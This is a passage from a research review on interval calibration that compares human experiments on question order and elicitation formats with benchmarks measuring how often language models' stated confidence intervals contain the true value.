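Welsh, Lee and Begg (2008), in *More-Or-Less Elicitation (MOLE)*, objected that Block and Harper used printed booklets, so people could have filled in the range before the estimate. Welsh and colleagues therefore ran their own comparison on a computer that unlocked each question only after the participant had answered the previous one. Their 36 students estimated how many circles, between 100 and 300, were on a screen, and they answered in several formats. In one format they gave a minimum, a maximum and their confidence in the range, and in another they gave a best guess before those three answers.

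Ranges given after a best guess were narrower on average (84.7 circles against 100.3) and had lower coverage (23.8% against 27.1%), but neither difference was significant. Average confidence was also about three percentage points lower after a best guess, so the gap between confidence and coverage hardly changed.

This experiment is weak evidence about calibration in either direction. The participants' estimates had almost no correlation with the true number of circles, whether or not they gave a best guess first. The sample was also small, and interval widths varied so much between people that a 16% difference was indistinguishable from chance.

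Bruza and colleagues ran a larger comparison and found clearly wider ranges after a best estimate. Their 307 psychology students answered 20 trivia questions about Australian football and 20 on general knowledge, giving ranges that they were 80% confident contained the answer. One randomly chosen group gave a best estimate before each range and the other gave only the range. The researchers divided each width by the true value, and averaged after dropping the most extreme fifth of values at each end:

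| Questions and respondents | Width, range only | Width, best estimate first | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, more knowledgeable | 4.1% | 7.4% | 80% |
| Football, less knowledgeable | 11.0% | 17.6% | 60% |
| General knowledge, more knowledgeable | 10.9% | 15.0% | 38% |
| General knowledge, less knowledgeable | 15.7% | 26.5% | 69% |

These large increases are in the width of the ranges. Bruza and colleagues also analysed the precision and accuracy of the answers, but not how often the ranges contained the truth. The narrow ranges were probably overprecise, as people's ranges on such questions usually are, in which case the wider ones would be better calibrated, but the experiment didn't measure this.

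The groups may also not have been comparable. The football analysis included 150 people who gave only ranges and 113 who gave a best estimate first. For general knowledge, the numbers were 163 and 117. If random assignment split people evenly, more people in the best-estimate group must have dropped out or left answers incomplete, perhaps because their questionnaire was longer. Those who finished may have been more careful people who would have given wider ranges anyway.

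Bruza and colleagues tested their explanation, that a best estimate uses up a round number, by counting the zeros at the end of each answer as a measure of rounding. Answers to the football questions averaged about 0.2 to 0.3 zeros, so most had none. They acknowledge that this is far less rounding than in other experiments. Counting zeros misses some rounding to multiples of five, but rounding on this scale still seems unlikely to widen ranges by 60% or more.

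#### Why these results differ from the direct test

Block and Harper, and Bruza and colleagues, fixed the confidence level in advance. Mandel and colleagues, and Welsh and colleagues, let people set a range and then say how confident they were in it, and neither team found a significant difference between the two orders. People who realise how little they know may widen the range when the confidence level is fixed and report lower confidence when it isn't. The data support this only slightly. Confidence was about three points lower after a best guess in Welsh and colleagues' experiment, but very slightly higher with the best estimate first in Mandel and colleagues' experiments.

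The type of quantity could also matter. All of Mandel and colleagues' answers were percentages, so an interval couldn't extend below 0 or above 100, and the average interval covered about two fifths of that scale. Some of Block and Harper's quantities, such as the area of Singapore, had no fixed upper limit, which left more room for intervals to widen. A test on language models should therefore include both percentages and open-ended quantities, and use a fixed confidence level.

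No later experiment, from 2021 to 2026, appears to have repeated the swap with people. The evidence that asking for the best estimate first widens the range therefore comes from comparisons with asking for the range alone. The experiments that changed only when the best estimate was asked for give no reason to expect more than a small effect.

### Numbers that come from someone else

Seeing someone else's estimate can affect people's ranges differently from producing their own. In Block and Harper's experiments, people who saw another person's estimates placed their ranges closer to those estimates. The correlation between the estimate shown and the middle of the range (on a log scale) was about 0.4 for 50% ranges and 0.53 for 90% ranges, compared with roughly zero for random pairings. People who saw an estimate gave narrower ranges than people who saw none in experiment 4, but not in experiment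 6.

A larger, more recent study looked at the whole spread of people's beliefs. Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024), in *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*, asked 732 Americans about the price of a night in a four-star hotel in central Rome. Some participants first said whether the average price was above or below $134, and others whether it was above or below $546. A control group saw neither number. In three of the five groups, participants then drew a histogram showing what share of rooms they thought fell into each of 16 price bands.

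The average standard deviation of these histograms was $151 in the control group, $141 after the low number and $134 after the high one. Both numbers made people's stated distributions significantly narrower, by 7% and 11%. Holm and colleagues had not planned this analysis. Their preregistered measure was the standard deviation divided by the mean, which fell only after the high number. Dividing by the mean complicates the comparison because the numbers also moved the mean, from $363 in the control group to $339 and $418. After the low number, the spread and the mean fell by about the same proportion, so the ratio stayed the same. After the high number, roughly half of the fall in the ratio came from the higher mean. Comparing interval widths relative to the best estimate would have the same problem if question order changed the best estimate.

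Holm and colleagues point out that a number well outside the range a person had in mind might stretch the distribution towards it, while one near the middle might compress it. A person's own best estimate lies near the middle, so if it acts as an anchor, on this reasoning it should compress the distribution. A 7% compression would be at the limit of what Mandel and colleagues' three experiments could detect.

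However, a histogram of hotel prices describes how much prices vary between rooms, and a person could be certain that they vary a lot. An interval around a single unknown number instead describes the person's own uncertainty. The result shows that an outside number can narrow a stated distribution, but it does not show that a forecaster's own best estimate narrows an interval.

The design also varied the order of answers in a way that comes close to the question. Participants who saw a number gave both an average and a histogram, and half gave the average first. Holm and colleagues repeated their analysis on the answers that came second and found very similar anchoring effects. They did this to check whether the effect of the outside number held up, so it doesn't show whether stating an average first made the histograms narrower.

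### Experts and novices

The clearest evidence for anchoring comes from professionals. In *Cognitive Errors in Estimation*, Heywood-Smith, Welsh and Begg (2008) gave 56 oil and gas staff technical scenarios like those they might meet at work, with true values from open-access field data. Participants who gave a best guess before an 80% range were more overconfident, as Tversky and Kahneman had predicted, and Bruza and colleagues report that their ranges were narrower. Numbers supplied by the experimenters could affect overconfidence just as strongly by shifting the whole range up or down.

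This result led to the suggestion that giving a best estimate first narrows experts' ranges and widens novices' ranges. Bruza and colleagues designed their experiment to test this, and found that both their more and less knowledgeable participants gave wider ranges after a best estimate. They argue that the more knowledgeable participants widened theirs less, but this depends on the statistical test and the scale. A standard analysis of variance on ranked widths showed no such difference for either set of questions (p = 0.59 and 0.84), while a test the researchers built for the purpose showed one for both (p < 0.001). On the football questions, the more knowledgeable group widened its ranges by 3.3% of the true value and the less knowledgeable group by 6.6%. Relative to the original widths, however, the more knowledgeable group widened its ranges more, by 80% compared with 60%.

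Their sample also contained few true experts. Fewer than a third said they knew at least as much about football as half the Australian population, and for general knowledge the researchers sorted people by how confident they felt. Bruza and colleagues accept that the experiment leaves open whether a best estimate would make true experts more overconfident.

Heywood-Smith and colleagues' own data don't support expertise as the explanation either, since participants with more expertise in the particular quantities were no more or less susceptible to bias. The difference from the student experiments could instead come from the technical scenarios, which gave participants information to reason from, whereas people answering trivia questions have to rely on memory. It could also be due to chance, since there were only 56 participants.

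Expertise doesn't reliably prevent overprecision. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* describes experts as more accurate than novices but also as giving narrower ranges, so the two groups are often similarly overprecise. Experts' narrower ranges can be well calibrated only if their errors have shrunk at least as much.

The case for asking experts for bounds first therefore rests mainly on one small study. None of the experiments here compares two groups of experts who give both bounds and a best estimate in different orders. Mandel and colleagues recruited from the general public and recommend repeating their test with experts.

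## Human experiments on separate bounds and other question formats

Some protocols for questioning experts put the bounds before the best estimate, although swapping the order has done little to improve people's intervals. Much of the research that inspired these protocols concerns other features of the question, such as whether people give each bound separately and whether they choose their own confidence level. Some of these features have changed coverage far more than order has.

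### The four-step method

One such protocol is IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Experts use the four-step method, giving a lowest value, a highest value, a best estimate and their confidence, in that order. They then discuss their answers as a group and revise them, and an analyst combines the revised figures. Under SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts also give upper and lower limits before a best estimate.

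The four-step method has three features that could each affect calibration: the order of the questions, a separate prompt for each bound, and a confidence level that the expert chooses. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, compared it with a three-point procedure. In both, experts gave a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess. The researchers assigned the confidence level in the three-point procedure, while experts using the four-step method judged their own confidence in the interval they had just given.

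The comparison included 24 epidemiologists and public health experts, who predicted rates of infectious disease, and 34 ecologists and biologists, who predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found less overconfidence with the four-step method (d = 0.61), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be negligible or very large. Question order can't explain the benefit, because the experts gave the bounds first in both procedures.

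Across the three studies by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues, 80% intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time, which they call a substantial improvement on earlier research. But the earlier research used different experts and different questions, so the improvement can't be credited to the bounds-first order either. A researcher who compared a language model's answers to the whole four-step prompt with its answers to a plain request for a 90% range would have the same difficulty isolating the effect of order.

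### Asking for each bound separately

Soll and Klayman asked people for 80% intervals in two ways. People gave either a single range that was 80% likely to contain the truth or a separate lower and upper bound, each with 90% confidence. The single ranges contained the truth 39% of the time, and the ranges formed by separate bounds contained it 57% of the time.

If people's errors follow a normal distribution, ranges with 39% coverage were about 40% as wide as they should have been, and ranges with 57% coverage were about 62% as wide. Asking for each bound separately would then have made the ranges roughly one and a half times as wide, but still much too narrow.

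The four-step method differs slightly from this format. Experts answer separate prompts for the lowest and highest realistic values, but they attach no probability to either bound. Soll and Klayman's result is therefore only indirect evidence for the method, and it isn't evidence for putting the best estimate last.

The sampling model can test Soll and Klayman's explanation that separate questions bring more evidence to mind. In the model, a second search helps mostly when people remember what they found in the first. A person who uses the full range of three recalled countries has 50% coverage. If she recalls three countries for the lower bound, then forgets them and recalls three others for the upper bound, her coverage is about 51%. If she keeps the first three in mind and adds three more before setting the upper bound, it rises to about 61%.

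This can't be the whole explanation, because separate questions widen intervals even when different people answer them. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, had one group give ranges, a second give only lower bounds and a third give only upper bounds. The bounds from the second and third groups were further apart than those from the first, although nobody in those two groups could carry evidence from one bound to the other. The simple sampling model predicts no difference in average width, because the average upper bound minus the average lower bound is the same whether or not both come from one person's sample.

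Perhaps people recall more cases when they have only one bound to think about. The wording may also matter. Teigen and Jørgensen distinguish inclusion questions, where people say which values the truth lies between, from exclusion questions, where they say which values it is unlikely to reach. People also gave wider intervals when asked for "improbable" upper and lower values. A test of order in language models should therefore word each bound the same way in both orders, because changing "lowest plausible" to "improbably low" could itself affect width.

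### Judging an interval instead of producing one

People often have little confidence in the intervals they produce. Teigen and Jørgensen's participants gave 90% intervals, then sometimes estimated that those intervals had a 50% chance or lower of being right. Overconfidence was smaller when people gave an interval without an assigned confidence level, which supports the confidence step of the four-step method. Someone who is only 60% confident in her range can say so, and a researcher doesn't have to score it as a 90% interval.

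Hansson and colleagues directly compared producing intervals with judging them. Twenty students each gave 120 intervals for the populations of countries, 40 each at the 50%, 75% and 100% levels. Another twenty students saw statements such as "the population of Burma lies between X and Y millions", with the bounds taken from the first group's answers, and judged the probability that each was correct.

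The students who judged intervals were much less overconfident than the group that produced them (p = 0.004). The judges' average probability exceeded the share of intervals that contained the truth by about ten percentage points. When the judges then produced their own intervals for the same countries, they became about as overconfident as the first group, so they had evidently not learned to produce better intervals by judging 120 of them.

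Hansson and colleagues had predicted this gap from their sampling model, but the prediction depends on the people who judge an interval recalling different cases from the people who produced it. If someone judged her own 90% interval using the same cases she had built it from, she would again call it 90% likely to contain the true value. Teigen and Jørgensen's participants often gave their own intervals a 50% chance, so either they thought of new cases when judging or they had never meant the intervals as 90% intervals.

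*More-Or-Less Elicitation*, a longer report with the same title as the 2008 paper by Welsh and colleagues, describes four experiments with a computer tool that avoids direct estimates. People make a series of choices, and the tool builds a range from the values those choices haven't ruled out. The tool greatly reduced overconfidence compared with eight procedures in which people estimated values directly, and its best guesses were more accurate. People using it state neither bounds nor a best estimate, so these results don't show which should come first.

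### Spreading probability over bins

SPIES (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates), which Haran developed in a dissertation on overprecision, extends the judging of intervals to the full range of possible answers. The researcher divides that range into bins, and the respondent gives the probability that the truth falls in each one.

Suppose a question has an answer between 0% and 100%, and a respondent divides her probability among ten bins. She puts 8% on 41–50, 23% on 51–60, 48% on 61–70 and 21% on 71–80. To get a 90% interval, a researcher can cut off 5% of the probability at each end. If the probability is spread evenly within each bin, this leaves an interval from about 47 to 78. Haran, Moore and Morewedge found that intervals obtained this way were wider than intervals people stated directly, and contained the correct answer more often. They argued that filling in the bins makes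 people consider outcomes they would otherwise ignore.

Hu and Simmons point out in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (2023) that the format could also widen the intervals without changing what anyone believes. A respondent who sees ten bins may feel she ought to put something in each. If the person in the example gave 2% to each of the six empty bins and scaled down the rest, her 90% interval would run from about 26 to 80. It would be 54 points wide instead of 31, even though she considered values in those six bins impossible.

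Hu and Simmons removed this problem by measuring everyone's confidence in the same way. In their second study, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score in an upcoming game. Some then filled in bins, some gave a 90% interval and some did neither. Finally, everyone rated their confidence that their prediction was within five points of the result, estimated the probability that it was, and chose whether to bet on it.

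Over ten preregistered studies, Hu and Simmons found that assigning probabilities to bins of possible outcomes usually made people more confident and sometimes made no difference. They had expected it to make people less confident. Filling in the bins seemed to reinforce the prediction people had already made. In the third study, the result was the same whether people filled in the bins before or after giving their best guess. This is evidence against the idea that people become more cautious if they consider the full range of outcomes before committing to a number.

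Their results cast doubt on the reason for the better coverage of SPIES intervals, but don't show that the coverage is poor, because the measure was confidence in a best guess and not how often intervals contained the truth. An earlier experiment by Haran and colleagues had seemed to avoid the problem of token entries, because people who had filled in bins for some questions gave wider ordinary intervals on later ones. Hu and Simmons could not reproduce this widening in what they considered a cleaner test.

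Interval width may also be a poor guide to how sure people feel. In the study of football fans, willingness to bet correlated at 0.28 with the ratings and probabilities, but only at −0.05 with the width of directly stated intervals and −0.11 with that of intervals derived from bins. A question format can therefore change the width and coverage of intervals without making people less willing to act on their best guess.

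### Whether narrow intervals are mistakes

Some researchers object that narrow intervals aren't always a sign of overconfidence. Yaniv and Foster argued in the 1990s that people giving an estimate trade accuracy against informativeness. Someone who asks when a parcel will arrive can plan around "between Tuesday and Thursday" but not around "some time this year", although the second answer is more likely to be right. People may do the same in experiments, giving a useful range and paying little attention to the unfamiliar instruction to be 90% sure.

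The objection also explains why format matters so much. When people choose a range, a narrower one seems like a better answer because it rules out more possibilities. When they judge the probability that a given range is correct, they have no reason to adjust their answer to seem more informative, because "50%" is no more informative than "90%". Asking for a single bound also removes some of the pressure to be informative, because a lower bound of 50 million is as exact as one of 60 million.

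Evidence for the objection comes from software development, where managers need ranges for the hours a task will take. Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken, in *Better Sure than Safe?* (2004), quote a developer who feared that very wide intervals would "be interpreted as a total lack of competence". They also asked 105 computer science students to estimate the hours that a programming task would take them, and gave each of four groups a different confidence level. Width here is the range divided by the estimate of the most likely effort:

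| Confidence requested | Students | Median width | Width needed to match the 50% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 26 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 24 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 27 | 0.7 | 3.1 |

The last column assumes that the 50% group's intervals were right and that the possible hours follow a normal distribution. The students' actual widths didn't increase at all. They probably understood that 99% means more certainty than 50%, since Hansson and colleagues' students, who each worked at three levels, gave wider intervals at higher levels. People seem to adjust their intervals for the level when they can compare it with another, but to give much the same range when they see only one.

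Professionals may feel more pressure than students to be precise. In three industrial projects that Jørgensen and colleagues examined, the ranges were supposed to be very likely to contain the actual hours, but did so for only 21% to 44% of activities. In 13 student projects, 90% ranges contained the actual hours 62% of the time on average. Relative to their estimates, the students' ranges were about twice as wide as the professionals'. However, the students had been taught about overconfidence and were working on different projects, so pressure isn't the only possible cause of the difference.

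The main reply to the objection is that people are still overconfident after allowing for it. Teigen and Jørgensen found that when people judged 90% intervals themselves, they gave them about a 50% chance of containing the answer, and the actual hit rates were lower still. A misreading of "90%", or a wish to be informative, can explain the drop from 90% to 50%, but not the rest of the shortfall. Participants in Mandel and colleagues' experiments chose their own confidence levels and were overconfident too.

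People are also overconfident when they give a full probability distribution instead of a range. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, had people fill in bins for quantities such as the commuting time of a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia. Such a distribution has to reflect both the variation in commuting times between workers and the respondent's uncertainty about the average. In three experiments, people's distributions were about as spread out as the real ones, so they were too narrow to also account for that uncertainty.

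For example, suppose that commuting times have a standard deviation of 15 minutes and that people's guesses about the average are typically off by 10 minutes. A calibrated distribution would have a standard deviation of about 18 minutes, the square root of 15² + 10². If both kinds of error are normally distributed, someone who uses 15 minutes will produce 90% intervals that contain the truth about 83% of the time. Soll and colleagues found that people were aware of their lack of knowledge but didn't know how to include it. Because they already admit their uncertainty, telling them to be honest about it is unlikely to help much.

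If people wish to be informative, the order of the questions should also affect their ranges, though none of these researchers tested this explanation. People who give only a range have to make it narrow enough to be useful, whereas people who have already written down a best estimate have given a precise answer and can make the range wider. This would explain why Block and Harper's participants gave wider 90% ranges after writing an estimate but not after forming one silently, since a reader never sees a silent estimate. It would also explain the lack of an effect in Mandel and colleagues' experiments, where people in both groups knew that they would give a best estimate at some point. A researcher could test the idea by telling half of a bounds-first group in advance that they will be asked for a best estimate afterward. If the explanation is right, the people who know this should give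 wider ranges.

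## How often language models' intervals contain the truth

Language models, like people, usually give intervals that are too narrow, but how much too narrow varies widely between benchmarks. Results range from 95% intervals that contained the truth only 9% of the time to 80% intervals that contained it about 80% of the time. No published benchmark appears to ask for both bounds before a best estimate, so these results can't show which order is better, but they do show how large the problem is and which other features of a question affect it.

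### Three benchmarks and what they ask for

Epstein and colleagues published FermiEval, a benchmark of rough-magnitude questions, in October 2025. Its 500 test questions come from Science Olympiad competitions. The prompt names a confidence level and asks only for a range. A model should give the same power of ten for both bounds if it assigns that power at least the stated probability. The main test used three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a fast version of Grok. On average, their 99% intervals contained the right power of ten 65% of the time.

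Hobor, Brcic and colleagues reported much lower coverage in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (April 2026). They asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 400 questions about population statistics on personality, health and the labour market. The correct answers came from raw survey data, so a model couldn't recall a published figure. In one prompt, they asked for a percentage and a 95% interval "as three numbers: value, lower, upper", which puts the best estimate first. Coverage ranged from 9% to 44%. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 9.5%.

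Some of that shortfall may come from vague questions. For example, a question about the percentage of people in Germany who are "extremely high in Conscientiousness" gives no cut-off. A well-calibrated model would widen its interval to allow for different cut-offs, but a miss could still come from misunderstanding the definition rather than from overconfidence about how conscientious Germans are. Most of the invalid replies were refusals to estimate or requests for clarification.

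Qin and Andriushchenko published QuantSightBench in the same month. Its 1,000 questions come from news articles and concern outcomes reported between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the silver supply deficit for 2025. In the main test, models could search a fixed collection of about 320,000 news articles before giving their 90% intervals. Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals contained the true value most often (79.1%), followed by those of Grok 4 (76.4%) and GPT-5.4 (75.3%). DeepSeek v3.2's contained it least often (61.5%).

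### Why asking for more certainty adds so little

In FermiEval, GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. With 500 questions, differences this small could be due to chance, so coverage was essentially flat. The computer science students who estimated programming hours also gave much the same range whatever level they saw. In both cases, each request named only one level. Requiring whole powers of ten may also help keep coverage flat, because a model can't widen an interval by less than a factor of ten.

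Epstein and colleagues explain the flat coverage with a theory they call the perception tunnel. Suppose the model's evidence supports a probability distribution F for the answer. In the theory, each reply is based on only a slice of F, used as if it were the whole distribution. The slice holds a fraction β of the probability, and its position varies at random from reply to reply. If the model's interval runs from the α/2 quantile to the 1 − α/2 quantile of the slice, it holds only (1 − α) × β of the probability in F.

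For example, if β is 0.65, the slice in one reply might run from the 20th to the 85th percentile of F. The model's 90% interval then runs from about the 23rd to the 82nd percentile and holds 58.5% of the probability. Requesting 99% widens the interval nearly to the edges of the slice, but it still holds only about 64%. Coverage can't exceed 65% at any requested level. The theory predicts coverage of about 59%, 62% and 64% at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels, roughly what GPT-4o-mini produced.

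The theory also implies a remedy that doesn't require knowing β. A researcher asks the same question many times, then takes the 5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds. In the example, the lower bound is equally likely to fall anywhere between the 3.25th and 38.25th percentiles of F. The point 5% of the way along that range is the 5th percentile of F, where the lower bound of a 90% interval belongs. Epstein and colleagues prove that this remedy works if the theory is true, but their experiments test other corrections. The remedy would fail if the model's answers were all based on the same narrow slice.

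Under the theory, question order makes no difference if the model takes its best estimate and both bounds from one slice, just as it makes none when people take them from one small sample of memories. Order would affect coverage only if it changed the size of the slice or made some positions more likely than others.

In QuantSightBench, coverage was less stubborn. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all widened their intervals when Qin and Andriushchenko raised the requested level from 80% to 90% and then to 95%. They didn't widen them enough, and the gap between requested and actual coverage grew with the level. This pattern helps to separate the perception tunnel from the idea that models adjust too little from a best estimate. The table compares a tunnel with β = 0.8 with a forecaster who has normally distributed beliefs and always moves 70% of the way from the best estimate to the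 correct bound:

| Requested level | Coverage under the perception tunnel | Coverage with 70% adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 63% |
| 90% | 72% | 75% |
| 95% | 76% | 83% |

The gap grows from 16 to 19 points under the tunnel and shrinks from 17 to 12 under constant adjustment. QuantSightBench's results therefore fit the tunnel better. They would also fit a model that is little affected by the number in the request, as the students seem to have been.

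Models do respond somewhat to the stated confidence level. When the prompt left it out, coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, and both models' interval scores became much worse. A wording change unrelated to question order can therefore shift coverage by about seven points.

### Whether more reasoning helps

Hobor and colleagues ran nine of their models at low, medium and high reasoning effort where the model allowed it. Across these models together, coverage didn't change significantly with effort (p = 0.25), but relative interval width increased (p = 0.001). Relative width is the interval's width divided by the best estimate, so lower best estimates could also explain some of the increase. OpenEstimate, an earlier benchmark they cite, likewise found little benefit from more reasoning.

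This comparison could hide a benefit of higher effort, because two of the models answered fewer questions at low effort. DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no valid answer to 88.8% of the questions at low effort because it used up its 2,000 tokens, and Gemini 3 Pro gave no valid answer to 21.5%. Both models answered every question at high effort. Hobor and colleagues think the models answered the easier questions at low effort, in which case the high-effort results include harder questions.

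Qin and Andriushchenko found a more favourable pattern when they gave models background information with each question. Coverage of 90% intervals, as of April 2026, was as follows:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not tested | 65.0% |

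Only the seven-point gain for Claude Opus 4.5 is clearly larger than chance would produce with about 1,000 questions. On Hobor and colleagues' questions, that model's typical error was nearly the same at low effort (23.6%) and high effort (22.9%). Perhaps reasoning helps a model use information it is given but can't supply a health statistic the model never learned.

Neither benchmark shows a general fall in coverage as reasoning gets longer. Hobor and colleagues also found comparable overconfidence in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, which had no thinking budget. Both findings are evidence against the hypothesis that intervals are too narrow mainly because a model's own reasoning narrows its beliefs and makes it overconfident. Longer reasoning might still narrow beliefs in some replies and bring up neglected possibilities in others, with little net effect on coverage.

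One result from FermiEval suggests that models have more uncertainty than their stated intervals show. Epstein and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer with a single power of ten and recorded the probability it gave to each possible first token. They then added answers to a set, most probable first, until their total probability reached the requested level. These sets contained the true answer 85%, 89% and 90% of the time at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels, far more often than the stated intervals did. But while the interval score improved at 95% and 99%, it worsened from 27.9 to 33.3 at 90%. The method removed both the written reasoning and the request for bounds, so either change could have caused the difference.

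### Wide intervals that still miss

Changing the question order would do little for a model whose intervals are in the wrong place if it only widened them. On an American health survey, Hobor and colleagues' models predicted a median prevalence of 18.0% when the true median was 40.3%. The models did very well on rare conditions and much worse on common ones. Hobor and colleagues call this an anchoring bias towards low values, but they didn't vary any anchor, so the result shows only that the estimates were too low.

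In QuantSightBench, coverage depended heavily on the size of the correct answer. Most models exceeded 80% for answers between 1 and 10, but for answers above 100,000, most fell below 65% and several below 50%. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models struggle to judge scale.

Grouping questions by their true values exaggerates this decline. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives a 90% interval of 20,000 to 100,000 for many similar quantities. About 5% of the answers will exceed 100,000, and all of those misses will fall in the top group. This effect probably accounts for only part of the decline, because a forecaster can usually tell a quantity in the tens from one in the hundreds of thousands. A fairer test would group questions by the model's median estimate, which the QuantSightBench prompt already collects.

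Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026), in *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*, reported the lowest average coverage of any benchmark here. In February 2026, they had eight models predict how well four algorithms for finding causes in data would perform on 13 datasets. On average, 15.9% of the predicted ranges contained the algorithm's true average performance. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 39.4%. GPT-5.2 reached 15.4% and Gemini 3 Pro 13.0%.

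These figures can't be compared with a nominal level. Venkatesh and colleagues averaged the ranges from three prompts, only one of which named a level, asking what ranges "capture 95% of typical outcomes". Single runs also vary more than the average of 100 runs, which was the quantity scored, so at least one prompt called for wider ranges than the scoring required. This makes the misses more striking than a shortfall from 95% would suggest.

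Venkatesh and colleagues add that seven of the eight models did worse than random guessing, since ranges drawn at random contained the truth 36.5% of the time. But this comparison ignores width. Two random points on a scale are a third of its length apart on average, so random ranges often contain the truth because they are wide. An interval score, which penalizes both width and misses, would show whether the models' ranges were less useful than random ones.

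### Results from newer models

The best calibration so far comes from forecasts of economics experiments. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans for studies whose results came out in 2026, after the models' reported training cut-offs. The models predicted each effect and gave its 10th and 90th percentiles, which form an 80% interval. In the November 2026 version, the intervals contained the result between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The rate for the older GPT-5.1 was 65.3%, the only one that differed significantly from 80%.

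The results are less precise than the 1,459 questions suggest, because they come from only 36 papers, or 21 for GPT-6 Astra. Moderate overprecision could go unnoticed in a sample that small. It's also hard to know why the models did so well. Vivalt's prompts told them to allow for both uncertainty about the effect and random variation in the study's sample. People tend to leave one source of uncertainty out, as Soll and colleagues found with commuting times, so this instruction may have helped. The models generally gave wider intervals where their errors were larger, so they weren't just giving the same generous interval every time.

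Vivalt also ran every request twice, which allows a rough check of the perception tunnel theory. If the theory is right, a model that perceives a smaller slice should change its answers more between runs. GPT-5.1 had the lowest coverage, and its forecasts changed by an average of 0.040 standard deviations between runs, compared with 0.011 to 0.019 for the other five models. This fits the theory, but GPT-5.1 was also the least accurate of the six, and a weaker model might be both less stable and more overconfident for other reasons.

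Coverage looks worse for forecasts of clinical trials. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, asked models to give a point estimate and a 90% interval for the difference in outcomes between two groups in a trial. As of November 2026, coverage was 70% for Claude Sonnet 5 and between 58% and 63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. Random variation within the trials accounts for roughly a fifth of Claude Sonnet 5's squared error. If the model had ignored this variation but was otherwise calibrated, with normally distributed errors, its coverage would still have been about 85%, so most of the shortfall must have another cause.

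*Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reported even lower coverage for DeepSeek V4, which forecast how a planned change would affect a machine-learning system. On one set of 144 cases, its 80% intervals contained the result 51.4% of the time. Adding a written explanation of why the change should work made the intervals 21% wider, but they contained the result 49.3% of the time. A researcher who measured only width would have thought the explanation made the model more cautious and better calibrated.

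Intervals that models calculate from data can also miss the truth too often. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) gave AI agents datasets to analyse and asked for 95% intervals around the effects they estimated. In results from a version dated October 2026, GPT-6 Astra's intervals contained the true effect 46% of the time. In 72% of the misses, the interval was centred well but too narrow, the opposite of the problem with the health survey. This task differs from stating an interval from memory because the result depends on whether the agent chooses and runs the right statistical method.

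### The order of the numbers in each prompt

The benchmarks that ask models to state an interval use several formats. For FermiEval, QuantSightBench, and the studies by Hobor and colleagues and Venkatesh and colleagues, the order in this table comes from the wording of the prompts. For the other three, it comes from the papers' descriptions of what they requested:

| Source and date | Numbers requested | Format | Nominal level | Coverage |
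|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues, October 2025 | Lower, upper | Range only | 90% to 99.8% | 65% on average at the 99% level |
| Venkatesh and colleagues, February 2026 | Lower, upper | Range only | 95% in one prompt, none in two | 5.8% to 39.4% |
| Hobor and colleagues, April 2026 | Value, lower, upper | Best estimate first | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko, April 2026 | Lower, median, upper | Best estimate between the bounds | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% |
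| Ning and colleagues, October 2026 | Point forecast and interval | Probably best estimate first | 80% | 49.3% to 51.4% |
| Vivalt, November 2026 | Mean and quantiles | Order not printed | 80% | 65.3% to 82.9% |
| Koyun, November 2026 | Point estimate and interval | Probably best estimate first | 90% | 58% to 70% |

These orders describe only the final answer. Like the FermiEval prompt, one of Venkatesh and colleagues' prompts lets the model give a best estimate it wasn't asked for, because the model is told to reason before giving the ranges. Their other two prompts allow no text except the ranges.

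In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (May 2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues asked models for probabilities instead of bounds. They told models a person's sex and current age, and the models guessed the age at which that person would die. The models then gave the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the correct probability from American life tables.

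Five reasoning models, including GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were close to calibrated on average, with 53.5% confidence and a 54.2% chance of being right. Six chat models were overconfident, with 66.5% confidence and a 52.8% chance of being right. Across all models, confidence was much too high for the one-year range, at 34.2% against a 9.6% chance of being right. The reasoning models' good average may be due to the format, given the finding that people are less overconfident when they judge an interval than when they produce one, or to life expectancy being a familiar subject with published tables.

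### Why comparing benchmarks cannot reveal an order effect

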